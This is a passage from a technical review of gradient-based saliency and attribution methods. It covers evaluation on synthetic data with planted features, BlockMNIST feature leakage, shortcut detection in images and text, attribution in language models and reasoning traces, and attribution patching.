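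*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) runs one deletion test that replaces pixels with average colours, starting with the least important. In a separate ROAD test, it estimates each missing pixel from its surroundings and adds a little noise, which keeps the image closer to a real photograph. *READ* (2026) studies video classifiers that process a video as a sequence of small patches, so one of its tests leaves the removed patches out of the sequence instead of filling the gaps. The paper also randomises all the weights and compares the maps, using the older test for the limited purpose that its critics accept.

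Gradients still have practical advantages in these comparisons. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) tests explanations for networks that label every pixel of a picture. A method that alters whole regions and records the effect did best on the deletion test, while a gradient-based map was the fastest and most stable. Combining the two kinds of evidence improved the deletion result over both gradient-based maps in every completed run, but took more computation. The deletion test favours the region method, however, because the method makes its map in much the same way as the test scores it. In the insertion test, a gradient-based map came first on both data sets.

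## Tests on models whose relevant features are known

The choice of filling matters in deletion tests because nobody knows beforehand which pixels a network uses. Researchers can avoid this problem by making data with a planted feature that a network must use to do well. They train the network, confirm that it uses the feature, and check whether the gradient is large at that feature.

Ordinary photographs do not allow this, because a network may recognise an object by its surroundings, as in the boat example. For this reason, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) instead places circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books.

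Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from the features that influence the trained model's output. These can differ because a network may ignore a feature that predicts the label if another one is available. Researchers who plant features in the data therefore still have to check which ones the network uses.

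### BlockMNIST

Shah and colleagues built a data set called BlockMNIST to find out why standard networks had done badly on DiffROAR. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square with diagonal lines across it, which looks the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

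The networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Setting every pixel in the patch's block to zero changed almost none of their predictions, so they were relying on the digit. Yet the gradients of the standard networks, one fully connected and the other an 18-layer residual network, highlighted the patch as well as the digit. In adversarially trained versions, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

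Shah and colleagues then made BlockMNIST-Top, which uses the same digits and patch but always places the digit at the top. The gradients of standard networks trained on these images highlighted the digit but not the patch. Shah and colleagues call the earlier result *feature leakage*, in which the gradient for one image also highlights the places where the useful feature appears in other images.

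The result held for other pairs of digits (2 and 4, 3 and 7) and for all ten digits. Shah and colleagues also considered whether the stray marks might be left over from the random starting weights. This is unlikely, because on four standard image data sets the gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and were uncorrelated with them.

### A signal in one of five places

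A smaller data set shows how leakage arises. Each example has ten inputs. One of the first five, chosen at random, is 1 or −1, and its sign is the class. The other nine are zero, so the last five are zero in every example. In the example (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), the third input carries the signal and the class is positive.

The simplest model that classifies every example correctly is

f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

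Its derivative is 1 for each of the first five inputs and 0 for each of the last five, whichever input carries the signal. A ReLU network could also compute a function that ignores small values:

g = Σᵢ [ReLU(xᵢ − 0.35) − ReLU(−xᵢ − 0.35)], for i from 1 to 5

This function classifies every example correctly too, but in the example above its derivative is 1 for x₃ and 0 for everything else.

Theorem 1 in the paper by Shah and colleagues concerns the kind of function that training produces in networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of infinite width. Earlier work had shown that if gradient descent converges in such a network, it ends at a max-margin classifier, which makes the weakest correct score as high as possible for a given total size of the weights. The theorem states that, for these data, there is a max-margin classifier whose loss gradient, for every example, has the same nonzero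 size on each of the five possible places and is zero on the other five. It also covers data with any even number d of blocks, each containing several numbers, as long as the noise is smaller than 1/(10d).

The theorem guarantees that such a classifier exists, but training might find a different one with the same margin. Shah and colleagues therefore trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on the ten-input data. The networks reached 100% accuracy, and their gradients were equal on all five places.

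The size of the weights may explain this. Two hidden units can compute f, because each can add up all five inputs. When the weights are divided between the two layers to make the sum of their squares as small as possible, that sum is about 9. The function g needs ten units, and when it is scaled to give the same scores of 1 and −1, the sum is about 33.

An attacker who can move every input by up to 0.35 can lower f from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, which flips the class, but can lower g only from 0.65 to 0.30. When Shah and colleagues trained networks to resist attacks of this size, the gradients marked only the input that carried the signal.

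### Is the gradient wrong?

Shah and colleagues conclude that standard networks "grossly violate" the assumption that inputs with larger derivatives are more relevant to the prediction. But the derivatives of f are all correct, as changing one input at a time in the example shows.

| Change to the example | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.65 |
| x₁ from 0 to −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| x₁ from 0 to −1 | 0 | 0 |
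| x₃ from 1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₆ from 0 to −1 | 1 | 0.65 |

A faint negative signal in x₁ lowers f by exactly the amount the derivative predicts. On this reading, a standard BlockMNIST network has large derivatives on the patch because traces of a digit there would change its output. Results from networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top support this. When Shah and colleagues gave these networks images with the digit at the bottom, accuracy fell to about 55%, close to guessing. The networks hardly respond to a digit at the bottom, and their derivatives there are small. A more direct test would be to draw a faint 1 over the patch in an image of a 0 and compare the change in the score with the change the gradient predicts.

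In an appendix, Shah and colleagues largely accept this reading. They write that the gradients include "counterfactual changes" in the patch's block and that this seems natural in hindsight. They object that a user will take the marks to mean that the patch itself mattered. That is a fair objection to how people use saliency maps, but it doesn't make the derivatives wrong.

The table also shows a limit to this defence. A full signal of −1 in x₁ cancels the evidence in both models, even though g's derivative with respect to x₁ is zero. So a digit appearing in a dark area of a map could still have an effect. The gradient correctly measures the effect of faint traces, but whether it does so for whole digits depends on the network.

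The gradient of f correctly ranks the inputs by how much the model relies on them across the whole data set, but it is misleading for this one example. Each of the first five inputs carries the signal in a fifth of all examples, so scrambling any of them across the data set does equal damage. In this example, though, x₁ is already zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing and the model doesn't rely on it.

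Multiplying the gradient by the input would fix the example, because the products are zero everywhere except at x₃. It helps less on BlockMNIST, where Shah and colleagues found that integrated gradients also marked the patch, probably because the patch has bright lines that the multiplication doesn't remove.

They also found leakage in four other methods, including occlusion, which covers a small square of the image and measures the change in the output. Occlusion uses no derivatives, so the importance it assigns to the patch suggests that covering part of the patch shifts the standard networks' scores, even though blanking all of it almost never changes their decisions. Whether these networks rely on the patch may therefore depend on whether we look at the score or the predicted class.

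### Objects pasted into scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), Yang and Kim planted features by pasting objects such as dogs and backpacks at random positions into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They used ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 images for each combination. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then tested what each one relied on.

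| Test images | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so each network requires its own feature but not the other. A good attribution method should give the object a higher score in the object network than in the scene network. Plain gradients showed little of this contrast, GradCAM showed much more, and SmoothGrad was in between.

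Plain gradients did better on two other tests, which measure false positives, here meaning high scores for objects that don't matter. One compares the scene network's map of a pasted object with its map of the same area before the object was added. The object is less useful than the scene behind it, so it should score lower. It did so most often with plain gradients and GradCAM.

The other test adds a dog whose pixels Yang and Kim adjusted until it barely changed the network's output. For most methods, again except plain gradients and GradCAM, adding the dog changed the score of that area by more than 10% in over 80% of images. Methods that multiply by the input did badly, as expected, because the dog is visible in the input.

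These results need not conflict with those from BlockMNIST, because the false-positive tests are less strict. A map passes the first of them if the dog is slightly dimmer than the bedroom floor it covers, even if the dog is still bright, whereas Shah and colleagues' BlockMNIST test required the patch to be dark.

Yang and Kim also controlled how useful dogs were for identifying the scene. When only the bamboo forests contained dogs during training, removing the dogs cut accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. When every kind of scene contained dogs, removing them cut it only from 95% to 93%. GradCAM's score for the dog closely followed this decline in importance, while the plain gradient's score changed much less. So a user who compares two networks by their gradient maps could easily miss a difference in how much they rely on the dog.

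### Forcing a network to use an artefact

A network trained on data with a planted feature may still rely on the original features. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, rule this out by changing the labels. They start with photographs of two similar bird species, keep each label with probability r, and otherwise switch it. They then add an artefact, such as a watermark or a blurred border, only to the images whose new label is positive. With r = 0.8, a network that uses only the birds has an expected accuracy of at most 80%. With r = 0.5, the birds don't help predict the label, so any accuracy well above 50% must come from the artefact.

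They trained 100 networks with r = 0.5 and five kinds of artefact, and kept the 70% that reached an accuracy above 95%. For each map, they computed the share of the total score that falls in the area F where the artefact can appear:

Attr(F) = Σ_{i in F} |sᵢ| / Σᵢ |sᵢ|

sᵢ is the score of pixel i. They expected a share near 100%, but none of the five methods, which included plain gradients and SmoothGrad, came consistently close. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the area covered 40% of the image. Random scores would average 40%.

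The measure penalises speckled maps heavily. Suppose the artefact covers 5% of the image and its pixels have derivatives ten times as large as the rest. A person would spot it at once, but its share is only 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95), or about 34%. When the share is low, much of the map is therefore misleading, but the artefact may still be easy to find.

Other results are harder to excuse. As a network's accuracy rose during training, it had to be using the artefact more, but for most methods the artefact's share either hardly rose or changed erratically. Making an artefact more conspicuous didn't reliably raise its share either. In the watermark tests, Zhou and colleagues also varied r and calculated the range in which the share should fall. The plain gradient's share stayed within that range for images with the watermark, but not for images without it.

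Images without the watermark are hard to score because the watermark's absence is the evidence for the negative class. Zhou and colleagues count marks as correct anywhere the artefact could have appeared, and criticise Yang and Kim for not allowing for this. Their rule would cover both halves of a BlockMNIST image, since the digit can appear in either. Marks on the patch would then not count as errors, but every other map would pass the test too.

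### Artificial lesions in brain scans

Medical images are a harder case because the relevant area is often tiny. In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) added two round lesions, each ten pixels across, to half of their images. The background was either artificial noise or a slice of a real brain scan. Networks trained to detect the lesions averaged 98.27% accuracy with the noise backgrounds and 94.21% with the brain scans.

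The plain gradient was among the better of eight methods on both backgrounds, and its maps were fairly sharp. Guided backpropagation and several other methods mostly reproduced the background. Because the lesions cover only about 0.6% of the image, Budding and colleagues put more weight on measures of whether the highest-scoring pixels are in a lesion. Nearly every method scored high on a more common measure, including some whose maps looked poor.

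In images without lesions, however, the gradient maps appeared to show lesions, mostly on the real brain scans. This looks like the BlockMNIST result. The network has learned to react to small spots in many positions, so small changes at the right places in a healthy scan would move its output towards "lesion". The derivatives may be correct, but a doctor could easily mistake the map for evidence of a lesion. The numerical scores don't reflect this problem, because Budding and colleagues could calculate them only for images with lesions.

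### A shortcut that nobody suspects

In all these studies, the researchers knew which features to look for, but people who check a real model usually don't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens without that knowledge, using hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays, and photographs of dogs.

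They gave every training image of one class a shortcut: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network used the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. If more than 85% of these images moved to the shortcut's class, they called the network a spurious model. For a normal model, that share had to stay below 10% for every class and every shortcut.

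They compared maps using SSIM, the similarity measure from the randomisation tests, and counted scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The plain gradient's scores for the hospital tag are below.

| Maps compared | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
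| Spurious and normal models, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Spurious and normal models, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

A bright tag on a gradient map is weak evidence that the model relies on the tag. The gradient marks the tag in models that use it (first row), but the values are nearly as high in models that do not use it to choose a class (second row), and for dog breeds they are higher.

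The last row concerns a user who has only untagged images. Low similarity means that the spurious model's maps look different from a normal model's, which is weak evidence of a shortcut because speckle alone makes maps differ, as Binder and colleagues showed. A user with one model also has no normal model to compare it with. Feature leakage could in principle help by marking the corner where a tag would appear, but few people would guess the cause from some bright dots in an empty corner. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods could conclusively reveal an unknown shortcut. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

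They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model. The median rating for spurious models was 3 among people who saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not they had been warned about possible shortcuts, and 4 among people who saw no explanation. The maps may have made people a little more cautious, but did not lead them to reject the model.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some types of explanation may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to compare how well different types do this.

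### Studies from 2025 and 2026

A watermark can stand out on a map because the model uses it or because it is conspicuous. To distinguish these explanations, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks on three sets of cat and dog photographs. In the first set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did. Networks trained on the first set used the watermark. They ranked a random dog above a random cat 92% of the time on images with a similar split, but only 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

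All the attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average score, whichever set the network had trained on. The presence of a watermark in a test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's relative score, while only 2% to 3% was explained by whether the watermark had been informative or merely common in training.

Clark and colleagues tested integrated gradients and several related methods, but not the plain gradient. For some of these methods, including integrated gradients, the watermark's advantage disappeared or reversed when they assigned high numbers to dark pixels instead of bright ones. This can happen when a method multiplies by the input, which the plain gradient does not do. But deconvolution marked the watermark under both codings, apparently because of the watermark's sharp edges, so a method that doesn't multiply by the input may still mark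 it.

They conclude that the scores depend on the image far more than on what the model learned. That may be too strong, because the watermark also affected networks that had never seen one. Those networks ranked dogs above cats 90% of the time on clean images and 87% when half the images had watermarks, so it wasn't an error for an attribution method to highlight the watermark. The finding is a bigger problem for users who hope to discover shortcuts, because a highlighted watermark didn't show whether the model had learned to use it as a shortcut.

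*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) uses a similar design, in which a bright pixel appears in the corner of one class of images only at test time. The network can't have learned to use this pixel but may still respond to it, so the same caution applies.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the model's response directly. In one of their tests, the images are silhouettes of artificial birds, and the correct score for a wing is how much erasing it lowers the model's output. The training data include birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble ones the network was trained on. In another test, on tables of numbers between 0 and 1, the correct score for an input is how much the output falls when that input drops by 0.01.

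These two definitions favour different methods. A drop of 0.01 is so small that the output nearly always changes by about 0.01 times the derivative, so the plain gradient should match that change almost by construction. Erasing a wing is a large change, which can have a large effect on a saturated output even though the derivative is zero. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found significant limitations in the nine methods they tested across three kinds of data.

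*AGOP-IxG* (2026) defines the correct attributions from the data instead. Two of its artificial tables each have 20 inputs, 15 of which are pure noise. For non-linear relationships, it multiplies the derivatives of the true function by the inputs and treats the products as the correct attributions. As with the simulation by Olden and colleagues, a method can fail this test and still describe the network correctly.

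### From artificial data to real models

Gradients did best when the planted feature was compact, present in the image, and something the user already had in mind, such as a lesion or a hospital tag. They also did well when the feature stayed in the same place. Real shortcuts may have none of these properties. For example, a difference in blur or lighting between two hospitals' scanners covers the whole image and has no edge that could show up on a gradient map.

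Good results on artificial data are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on real images. Yang and Kim acknowledge this, but argue that a method that fails an easy test is also likely to fail a harder one. *AttributionLab* (2023) similarly defends its fully synthetic tests as a laboratory check to run before using a method in practice.

The argument holds only if the failure isn't peculiar to the test. Feature leakage probably isn't peculiar to BlockMNIST, since objects in photographs also vary in position and share edges and textures with their backgrounds. But we don't know which features of a photograph a model relies on, so the negative DiffROAR scores are consistent with leakage but don't prove it. The low shares that Zhou and colleagues report are less certain to carry over, because they depend partly on how the measure treats speckle.

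Zhou and colleagues suggest that, before using a method to examine a real model, developers plant an artefact in their own data, train a network that has to use it, and check whether the method finds it. A hospital could do this with its own X-rays and the same type of network it plans to use. The result would apply only to artefacts like the planted one, so it would make sense to try a faint blur as well as a bright tag.

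## Input gradients for text and language models

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A token such as "hate" can't change by a small amount, as a pixel's brightness can, so the output has no derivative with respect to it. But the network first replaces each token with a vector, a row of numbers learned in training, and software can differentiate the output with respect to those numbers. This gives each token from ten to several thousand derivatives, while a user who wants to highlight the important words needs one score per word.

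### From many derivatives to one score

Let e be a token's vector and g the gradient of the output with respect to e. Researchers usually reduce g to a single score in one of two ways. The *norm*, √(g₁² + g₂² + …), is the fastest rate at which the output can change as e moves. The *dot product*, g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + …, is gradient times input summed over the vector, and it estimates how far the output would fall if e were set to zero.

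These scores can rank tokens differently even when each vector has only two numbers. Suppose the output is a score for "negative review":

| Token | Vector | Gradient | Norm | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | (2, 1) | (1, −2) | 2.24 | 0 |
| dull | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | 1.5 |

"Film" ranks first by the norm, and "dull" ranks first by the dot product. The dot product estimates only the effect of replacing a word's vector with zeros, so a value of zero for "film" doesn't mean that the word makes no difference. Replacing "film" with a word at (1, 2) changes the vector by (−1, 1), and the gradient predicts that the score will fall by 3.

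The dot product g·e, where e is a word's embedding and g is the gradient with respect to that embedding, goes back to *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014). The paper represents each word as a vector of zeros with a single 1 at the word's position in the vocabulary. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to that 1 is g·e.

Some researchers instead take the plain mean of the derivatives, which is hard to justify. If we flip the sign of the second number in every token's vector, and of every weight that multiplies it, the model's outputs stay the same. But the gradient for "film" changes from (1, −2) to (1, 2), so its mean changes from −0.5 to 1.5. The norm and the dot product don't change.

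### Steps to places where there is no word

A small step from a token's vector almost always ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any token. The derivative still correctly describes what would happen if the network encoded that token slightly differently at that one position, but no text can produce that change.

A model's outputs on any set of texts, however large, don't determine these derivatives. Suppose each token's vector is a single whole number, x. Adding 0.5 sin(2πx) to the model's output doesn't change it for any text, because the sine is zero at every whole number, but it raises the derivative at every token by about 3.14. Real networks are unlikely to contain such a term, but one still has to test whether the derivative at one word predicts the effect of switching to another.

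*Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) notes that people usually look at the size of a word's gradient rather than its direction, because they can't move the word along the gradient. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that local sensitivity doesn't match the size of the changes people make, such as masking a whole token.

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses the gradient norm to bound how much a model's responses to two prompts with the same meaning can differ. It drops the error term in Taylor's theorem by assuming that such prompts lie close together. This is a strong assumption, since changing even one word can move a prompt far from the original.

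Integrated gradients has the same problem along its whole path, because the points between a word and the reference are vectors that never appeared in training. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) therefore chooses intermediate points close to real words, and *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also tries to space them evenly.

### Early heat maps and the case against attention

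Denil and colleagues used the dot product to shorten film reviews, keeping the sentences that would need to change least to alter the network's classification. A separate classifier, trained on full reviews, was right 82.84% of the time on reviews cut to a fifth of their sentences, compared with 83.04% on the full reviews and 73.20% when the sentences were chosen at random. The dot product clearly found sentences that carry the sentiment. The result is weaker evidence of what the original network relied on, because a different model classified the shortened reviews.

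In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) drew heat maps of the absolute value of the derivative with respect to each number in each word's vector. They compared how three recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, judged sentiment. For "I hate the movie", the derivatives were largest at "hate" in all three networks.

For the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network's large derivatives were all in the second clause, yet the network correctly rated the sentence very negative. When Li and colleagues gave it only the second clause, it rated the text positive with high confidence, so the negative rating must have come from "I hate the movie", where the derivatives were small. They conclude that first derivatives may be too rough a guide to a highly non-linear model. Saturation could produce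 this pattern, because once "hate" has made the rating very negative, small changes to its vector may barely affect the rating.

*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) objects that derivative scores treat the decision as a linear combination of the inputs, and proposes erasing words and measuring the effect instead.

At each position, an attention mechanism computes a weighted average of the vectors at other positions. Many researchers used these weights to judge how important each input was, since the weights add up to 1 and the network already computes them to make its prediction. Bastings and Filippova argue against this in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. They see no reason to prefer attention weights to methods designed for the purpose if a developer wants to know which input words mattered most to a prediction.

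Their main argument is that a gradient reflects the whole computation from input to output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle. By that step, the vector at "movie" may already contain information from "hate", so a large weight on "movie" need not mean that the word itself mattered. They also cite work in which quite different attention weights gave the same prediction. Attention takes slightly less computation, but a gradient needs only one line of code and one backward pass.

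This is a good argument that gradients address the developer's question, but it doesn't show that they answer it correctly. Bastings and Filippova ran no experiments in that paper and endorsed no particular method. They also point out that one score per word can't explain how the words interact.

### Planted shortcuts in text

A later paper supplied the experiments. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted invented tokens in three collections of text: short film reviews, long film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They used three kinds of shortcut:

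- a single token that gives away the label
- a token that gives away the label only if another special token is also present
- a pair of tokens whose order gives away the label

Adding the examples with shortcuts made each data set 20% larger. Models trained on the larger data sets were at least 99.7% accurate on test texts where only the shortcut predicted the label, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate. So the models trained on the larger data sets had learned the shortcut.

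The models were BERT (a transformer) and an LSTM (a recurrent network). The table shows precision, the share of the shortcut's tokens that a score ranked first (for single-token shortcuts) or in the top two (for all others). Each range covers the three data sets.

| Score | Model | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | BERT | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
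| Norm | LSTM | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Dot product | BERT | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Dot product | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| Mean | BERT | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 | 0.41–0.44 |

Ranking tokens by the norm of the gradient found nearly every shortcut in BERT, while ranking them by the mean of the same derivatives missed more than half. For the LSTM, the dot product of the gradient and the token embedding usually worked better than the norm. A precision near 0.5 on a two-token shortcut can mean that the score reliably ranks one token near the top and the other far down. On the toxicity data, a user reading the LSTM's tokens in order of gradient norm would have had to reach the 26th token, on average, to find both parts of a token-in-context shortcut.

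More elaborate methods didn't beat the norm on BERT. Integrated gradients with a reference of zeros had the same precision as the dot product. Using a mask token as the reference raised its precision, but it was still well below the norm's. LIME, using 3,000 altered copies of each text, matched the norm on single-token shortcuts but not on the others.

Bastings and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy, which fits what Balduzzi and colleagues found for image networks. All of the Bastings results come from a single training run, and the planted tokens were unlike anything else in the text. Precision was measured only on models that had learned the shortcut, so it doesn't show whether the norm would also highlight an odd token that a model ignores, as gradient maps did with the hospital tag.

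### Prompts and large language models

A large language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so the user must choose an output to differentiate, such as the logit of one next token. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in which the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass took 0.027 seconds.

They tested gradient scores on six models with between 1 and 4 billion parameters, on two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating from German to English. They replaced the top 5%, 10% or 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. For the smallest LLaMA model on last-word prediction, their summary of these falls was −1.30 for the norm, −1.28 for the dot product, −1.19 for integrated gradients and −0.26 for random choice.

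All these scores beat random choice for every model and task, a much better result than plain gradients achieved on photographs in ROAR. The norm beat the dot product in six of the twelve comparisons, which is a little surprising because the dot product estimates exactly the change that the test makes.

Liu and colleagues got better results by changing the output rather than the reduction. Their *Fisher Scope* finds the direction in the model's final vector in which a small change most alters the next-token probabilities as a whole, and measures sensitivity along it. Changes that raise all the logits equally don't affect this measure, so it avoids the defect of single logits that Srinivas and Fleuret described. Fisher Scope or a related score was significantly better than the best older method in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

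They take success on this test to mean that local sensitivity reliably shows what the model depends on. But they compared gradients only with other gradients and with chance. In one example, they also saw high scores for early tokens, which they attribute to "attention sinks", tokens that attract attention regardless of their content.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, report weaker results on Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their test randomly keeps or blanks each token, with probabilities based on the token's score. An older version of the test was unfair because it kept more words for some methods than for others. On long film reviews, it kept about 20 words for gradient methods and 80 for random scores. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that the test keeps the same expected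 share of the text for every method.

When the test kept the high-scoring words, plain gradients preserved the models' predictions better than random scores did, averaging 0.500 against 0.427 on one model and 0.467 against 0.365 on the other. When it removed those words, gradients beat random scores on one model (0.878 to 0.779) but not on the other (0.490 to 0.499). The methods beat random scores only when the target share was above half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need context or because the top of each ranking is in the wrong order.

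The comparison with attention is also less settled than Bastings and Filippova's argument suggests. *ICE* (2026) found that attention did better than gradients on short texts and about equally well on long ones. The result also depended on whether the test deleted words or replaced them with other text. For one Llama model judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention's win rate was 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with replacement, while the gradient's was higher with replacement.

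All of this work requires access to the model's internals. A user who can use a proprietary model only through a chat window can delete words from a prompt but can't compute a gradient.

### Long contexts and reasoning

When a language model answers from a long context, users often want to know which passages led to the answer. *TracLLM* (2025) adds up the gradient norms of the tokens in each passage and finds the result noisy and less accurate than other methods. Norms are never negative, so this sum also favours long passages.

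*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the derivatives in the backward pass with secant slopes. It runs the model twice, once on the original prompt and once with the chosen tokens masked, and records every internal value. Each secant slope is the change in a step's output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. For the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from the section on proofs, the secant slope between 0 and 2 is ½, although the derivative at 2 is zero. The tokens' scores add up to the measured change in the log-probability of the whole response.

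On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method gave the best result of seven methods in 10 of 13 deletion tests. In a timing test, it took about 11 seconds to process 16 examples. The deletion test masks tokens in the same way as the method, which probably helps it. Plain gradients were not among the seven methods compared. Long contexts remained hard. When a question asked for eight facts scattered through a long text, the tenth of tokens it ranked highest contained only 13.6% of the evidence, though this was the highest share of any method.

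Reasoning models add another difficulty because they write out many steps before they answer. Suppose a prompt says that Anna is 7 and Ben is twice as old. The model writes "Ben is 14" and then answers "14". Once written, the 14 in the reasoning becomes an input, and the model can copy it into the final answer. The gradient for the answer may therefore be large at that 14 and small at the 7 in the prompt. The gradient can't pass from the written 14 back to the 7, because choosing a token is a discrete step with no useful derivative.

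Li and colleagues saw a mild form of this in 2015. As their network reproduced a sentence, the derivatives shifted from the original words to the ones it had just written. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026) describes the problem as a general failure of attribution on long reasoning, and adds that older methods are slow. Its method, FlashTrace, is over 130 times as fast as existing ones. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) reports that images lose credit in the same way when a model reasons about them.

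The usual remedy is to trace the credit back in stages. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) score how much each generated token depends on the prompt and on every earlier generated token, and scale each token's scores to add up to 1. They then multiply the scores along each path and add the products. If 0.9 of the answer's credit goes to the written 14 and 0.1 to the 7, and 0.6 of the written 14's credit goes to the 7, then the 7 gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64. They report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40%.

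Scores other than gradients also have this problem. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces sources through conversations in which a model acts as an agent. On one data set, staged tracing raised the share of true sources found from 18% to 87% with two non-gradient scores, one of them based on average attention.

The gradient method that takes the least computation may be good enough for analyzing a chain of reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) uses gradients to measure how much one step influences another and pick out a small core of steps. Simple gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients gave cores of similar size. Integrated gradients did slightly better but took much more computation.

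### Attribution patching

Researchers often want to know which components of a language model produce a behaviour. *Activation patching* tests this by running the model on two contrasting prompts, copying one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measuring the change in the output. It needs a separate run for each component, and *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) notes that this is prohibitive for long texts.

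*Attribution patching* estimates all these effects from one backward pass. As *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) sets out, if a is a component's activation on the original prompt and a′ its activation on the other, the estimate is

g · (a′ − a)

where g is the gradient of the output with respect to a. This is the same calculation as the word swap at the start of the section, and it can fail for the same reason, since the swap may be far too large for a linear estimate.

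*AtP* (2024) finds that linear estimates of patching miss many effects where attention is saturated. Suppose a position divides its attention between two others, and the score difference that controls the split is −6. One of them gets a weight of 0.0025, and the slope of that weight with respect to the score difference is also about 0.0025. If patching raises the difference by 8, the linear estimate of the weight's increase is 0.02, but the actual increase is 0.88. The paper proposes recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the linear estimate only for the rest of the network. Taking the slope halfway along the change also helps in this example, giving an estimate of 0.84. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) likewise finds that midpoint gradients come close to the exact effect at the position where the model gives its answer.

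*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists cancellation as another known cause of failure. Effects with opposite signs can cancel in the gradient at one point without cancelling over the whole change. The paper proposes a correction that accounts for curvature.

The errors can be large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which favours the method, found that its estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and were about twice the correct size. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and exact effects in one of the two robot-control models it tested. One type of altered instruction had the largest positive estimate but a negative exact effect.

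In GPT-2, an early language model, four components accounted for 80% of the error in the linear estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* therefore patches a small number of components exactly and uses the results to correct the other estimates. These exact runs also show whether the linear estimate works in the model being studied, which can't be determined from the gradient alone.

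## Studies of people who use gradient maps

A faithful map is useful only if people draw the right conclusions from it. Researchers have therefore measured how well people judge a model when given maps.

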